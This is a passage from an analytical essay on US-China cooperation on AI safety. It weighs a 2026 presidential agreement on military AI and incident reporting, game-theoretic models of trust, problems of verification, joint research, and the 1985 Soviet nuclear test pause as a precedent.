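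The Chinese wording on human control is broader than Bessent's, since it covers civilian AI too, but it is also vaguer. If a general approves an attack and lets drones choose the targets, a human has been involved in launching the operation, but people could disagree about whether the drones are under human control. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The September agreement is better established than the November one because both governments published nearly the same text, while the November announcement is more like a shared attitude that one side has described in detail.

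By early December it was still unclear whether officials could use the incident channel, or whether they had held the promised November session of the dialogue separately from the presidents' conversation. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investors' article that cites the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation on the agenda alongside trade and Taiwan. It also reports that Beijing had announced export controls on certain robots and was expected to restrict some AI products next, so both governments were adding restrictions while they prepared to talk.

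Even a working channel would cover only part of the problem. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri, the law professor who criticised the argument that regulation means losing to China, called the September agreement a good first step. But he pointed out that incident notices come after something has gone wrong, and he wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be harder to agree on, because requirements that delay a release are closer to the restraint in the first version of the game, in which a player who holds back gets nothing if the other does not.

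### The leaders' own interests

Perhaps Trump and Xi agreed because it suited them both, and what their governments thought of each other's motives made little difference. The Straits Times reported that Alicia García Herrero of the bank Natixis called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping a spiral of American export controls. The countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, thought both leaders wanted to strengthen their personal ties before the arrival of a new Congress that included Democrats who favour stricter chip controls. The agreement also gave Trump a success to announce, and Bessent ranked it among the trip's main achievements.

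We can represent this explanation in the game by changing the payoffs. Suppose a leader gains 0.2 in prestige from announcing an incident channel, whether or not anyone uses it. If he signs and the other country doesn't cooperate, his payoff is then 1.1 instead of 0.9. That is more than the 1 he would get by staying out, so he would sign even if he were certain that the other side would never send a message. Signing an agreement that risks little is therefore poor evidence of trust.

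The announcements of 2026 all came from presidential meetings, which supports this explanation. The agreements are narrow, as the assurance game predicts, but the leaders' interests could also explain that. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he would rather race while China holds back than have both countries hold back, he is in a prisoner's dilemma and would refuse serious limits however much he trusted Xi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

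Perceived motives can still affect what a leader thinks is in his interest. García Herrero said that officials in Beijing attributed the latest chip rules to divisions within Trump's administration, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Cooperation would have looked less worthwhile if they had believed that Trump himself was determined to contain China.

An embarrassing accident would help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agents hacked an American hospital. If Beijing reported it promptly, with no summit approaching, that would suggest officials valued the channel itself, because neither leader would gain much prestige from the report. If Beijing kept quiet and American investigators discovered the cause on their own, it would begin to look as if the leaders had mainly wanted to announce the channel.

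### Making a warning believable

A government that receives a message over a hotline still has to decide whether to believe it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and wondered how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government that had ordered an attack might well call it an accident too.

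By Bayes' rule, a bare denial would help little. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion by American agents is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. American officials would always report an accident truthfully, but would also call an attack an accident 90 per cent of the time. Their denial raises the probability of an accident only from 0.5 to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Now suppose they also hand over records of what the agents did. If they could produce convincing records after 90 per cent of accidents and forge them after only 20 per cent of attacks, the probability rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

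The two governments would have to agree in advance which records to exchange, because nobody will settle that during a crisis. Companies hold most of the records and would worry that sharing them would expose how their systems work. A government might also hesitate to reveal which of its networks the agents had reached.

### Limits that bind both sides

A government that accepts a limit itself is harder to accuse of using safety to hold back its rival. But equal limits on the pace of development would still preserve the American lead. Limits on particular acts avoid this problem. Both governments could promise not to let AI systems attack hospitals or launch nuclear weapons, regardless of which country has the better models.

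Promises that neither government is likely to want to break are easy to make, but for the same reason they are weak evidence of motives. A promise to delay a valuable model until it had passed an agreed test would be stronger evidence, but a government that kept it would lose far more if the other side cheated.

Verification reduces the harm of being let down. If inspectors discovered cheating early, the country that had kept its promise could resume development before it fell far behind. Suppose this raised the value of being let down from 0 to 0.6. The threshold for restraint would then fall from 0.5 to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, so a country would need much less trust to accept the same limit.

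Checking AI is difficult. Inspectors could count chips in a large data centre, measure its electricity use and compare both with the developer's records of its training runs. But they might miss a model trained across many small sites, and a developer can improve a model with better methods, without using more chips. Inspectors with enough access to catch such things could also steal secrets.

Countries can also become suspicious of the equipment used to verify an agreement. Chips that report their location could in principle help with verification, but China's internet regulator has already cited American plans for such chips against Nvidia. A tracking device that one country designs and the other has to install will probably look like a spying tool, whatever its purpose.

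### What rivals can safely work on together

Joint research on verification might ease that suspicion, because both countries could examine how the device works. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines whether cooperation in different research areas could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols for safety work may be suitable for cooperation.

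By their criteria, some work that sounds cooperative would be risky. Comparing general methods for testing whether a model deceives its users reveals little, but sharing detailed results from a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could reveal to a rival what the model can do and show an attacker where to look. The same topic can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how much detail the researchers exchange.

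The paper identifies areas where scientists could cooperate, but their governments may not let them. Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz reviews, examined when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing more complex technology required engineers to work together more closely, which took more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Advanced AI is complex, so countries may find it hardest to share the methods that would be most useful.

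Joint safety work can also backfire. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues of a technology race in which investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The effect of a shared technique for controlling AI agents would depend on whether developers used it to make the same systems safer or to release riskier ones.

### A Soviet pause and American seismologists

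In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration questioned his motive, dismissing the offer as propaganda and pointing out that the Soviet Union had recently finished a series of tests. It also raised a practical objection, arguing that nobody could verify a ban well enough.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, addressed the practical objection by reaching an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences when the two governments could not agree. Under this agreement, American seismologists working unofficially set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in July 1986. Their presence showed that Gorbachev would back his offer by allowing foreigners to collect evidence on Soviet territory, though it didn't prove that he was sincere.

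But the United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Gorbachev had paused alone for about 18 months, the outcome with a payoff of 0 in the assurance game. That December, the two countries signed a missile treaty that allowed inspections on each other's territory, although the seismologists were only one of many influences on it. An underground explosion shakes the ground hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a dangerous training run may look much like other work in a data centre. The Soviet pause is therefore evidence that outside experts can make an offer more credible, but weaker evidence that anyone could monitor a pause in AI.

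### Common evidence and private conversations

Scientists from several countries can also assess the danger together, so that no government has to rely on a rival's account of it. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has more than 100 expert authors. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, takes two concerns from it, AI's effects on cyberattacks and on the misuse of biology. Later that year Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, pointed out Anthropic's commercial interest in restraining China. Xiao was evidently willing to accept warnings from an international group while being critical of an American company's motives.

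A joint assessment can correct the belief that one country invented the danger. It helps less with suspicion of a remedy, since two governments can read the same chapter on cyberattacks and disagree about chip controls. It also relies on developers for much of the evidence about unreleased models, and having many signatories does not make up for evidence that developers withhold.

Xiao reports that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued their unofficial (Track II) talks over the past few years. They have discussed loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and the meaning of basic terms. The last topic matters because an American who has heard what a Chinese colleague means by *anquan* is less likely to mistake a statement about losing control of AI for one about censorship, or the reverse.

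Experts can also explore an idea without committing their governments to it, and the people who pushed for China's AI safety association had spent years in such conversations. But Chinese participants depend on the state for their positions, and Americans who attend can be accused of helping Chinese propaganda, as Senator Bernie Sanders was. Experts may come to trust one another without gaining influence over the officials who write the chip rules. Xiao, who has taken part in the field for years, also has a professional reason to stress the value of these meetings.

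### Separating safety from the lead

Governments could also stop combining requests for safety with requests to preserve a lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They draw this lesson from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan. They also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

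Amodei's essay combined pacing with chip controls, whereas the September agreement asked neither side for concessions on chips. Reactive devaluation could still make each government think less of the other's proposals, but a request to report accidents gives neither a reason to object over who leads in AI. Beijing would likewise make its own warnings more credible by repeating them without asking Washington to lift export controls.

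Keeping AI safety talks separate from talks about chip access helps countries set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but it could make a larger bargain impossible. China may have little reason to accept strict limits on AI unless it gets something in return, and access to chips is one of the things it wants most.

It is also hard to keep the military understanding and competition apart in public. Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, but he made his case for an American lead in the same interview. A Chinese official could accept what he said about the understanding and still wonder whether the desire for a lead explained American policy. Separate documents let the two governments agree on one subject while disagreeing on the other, but each will still read everything the other says.
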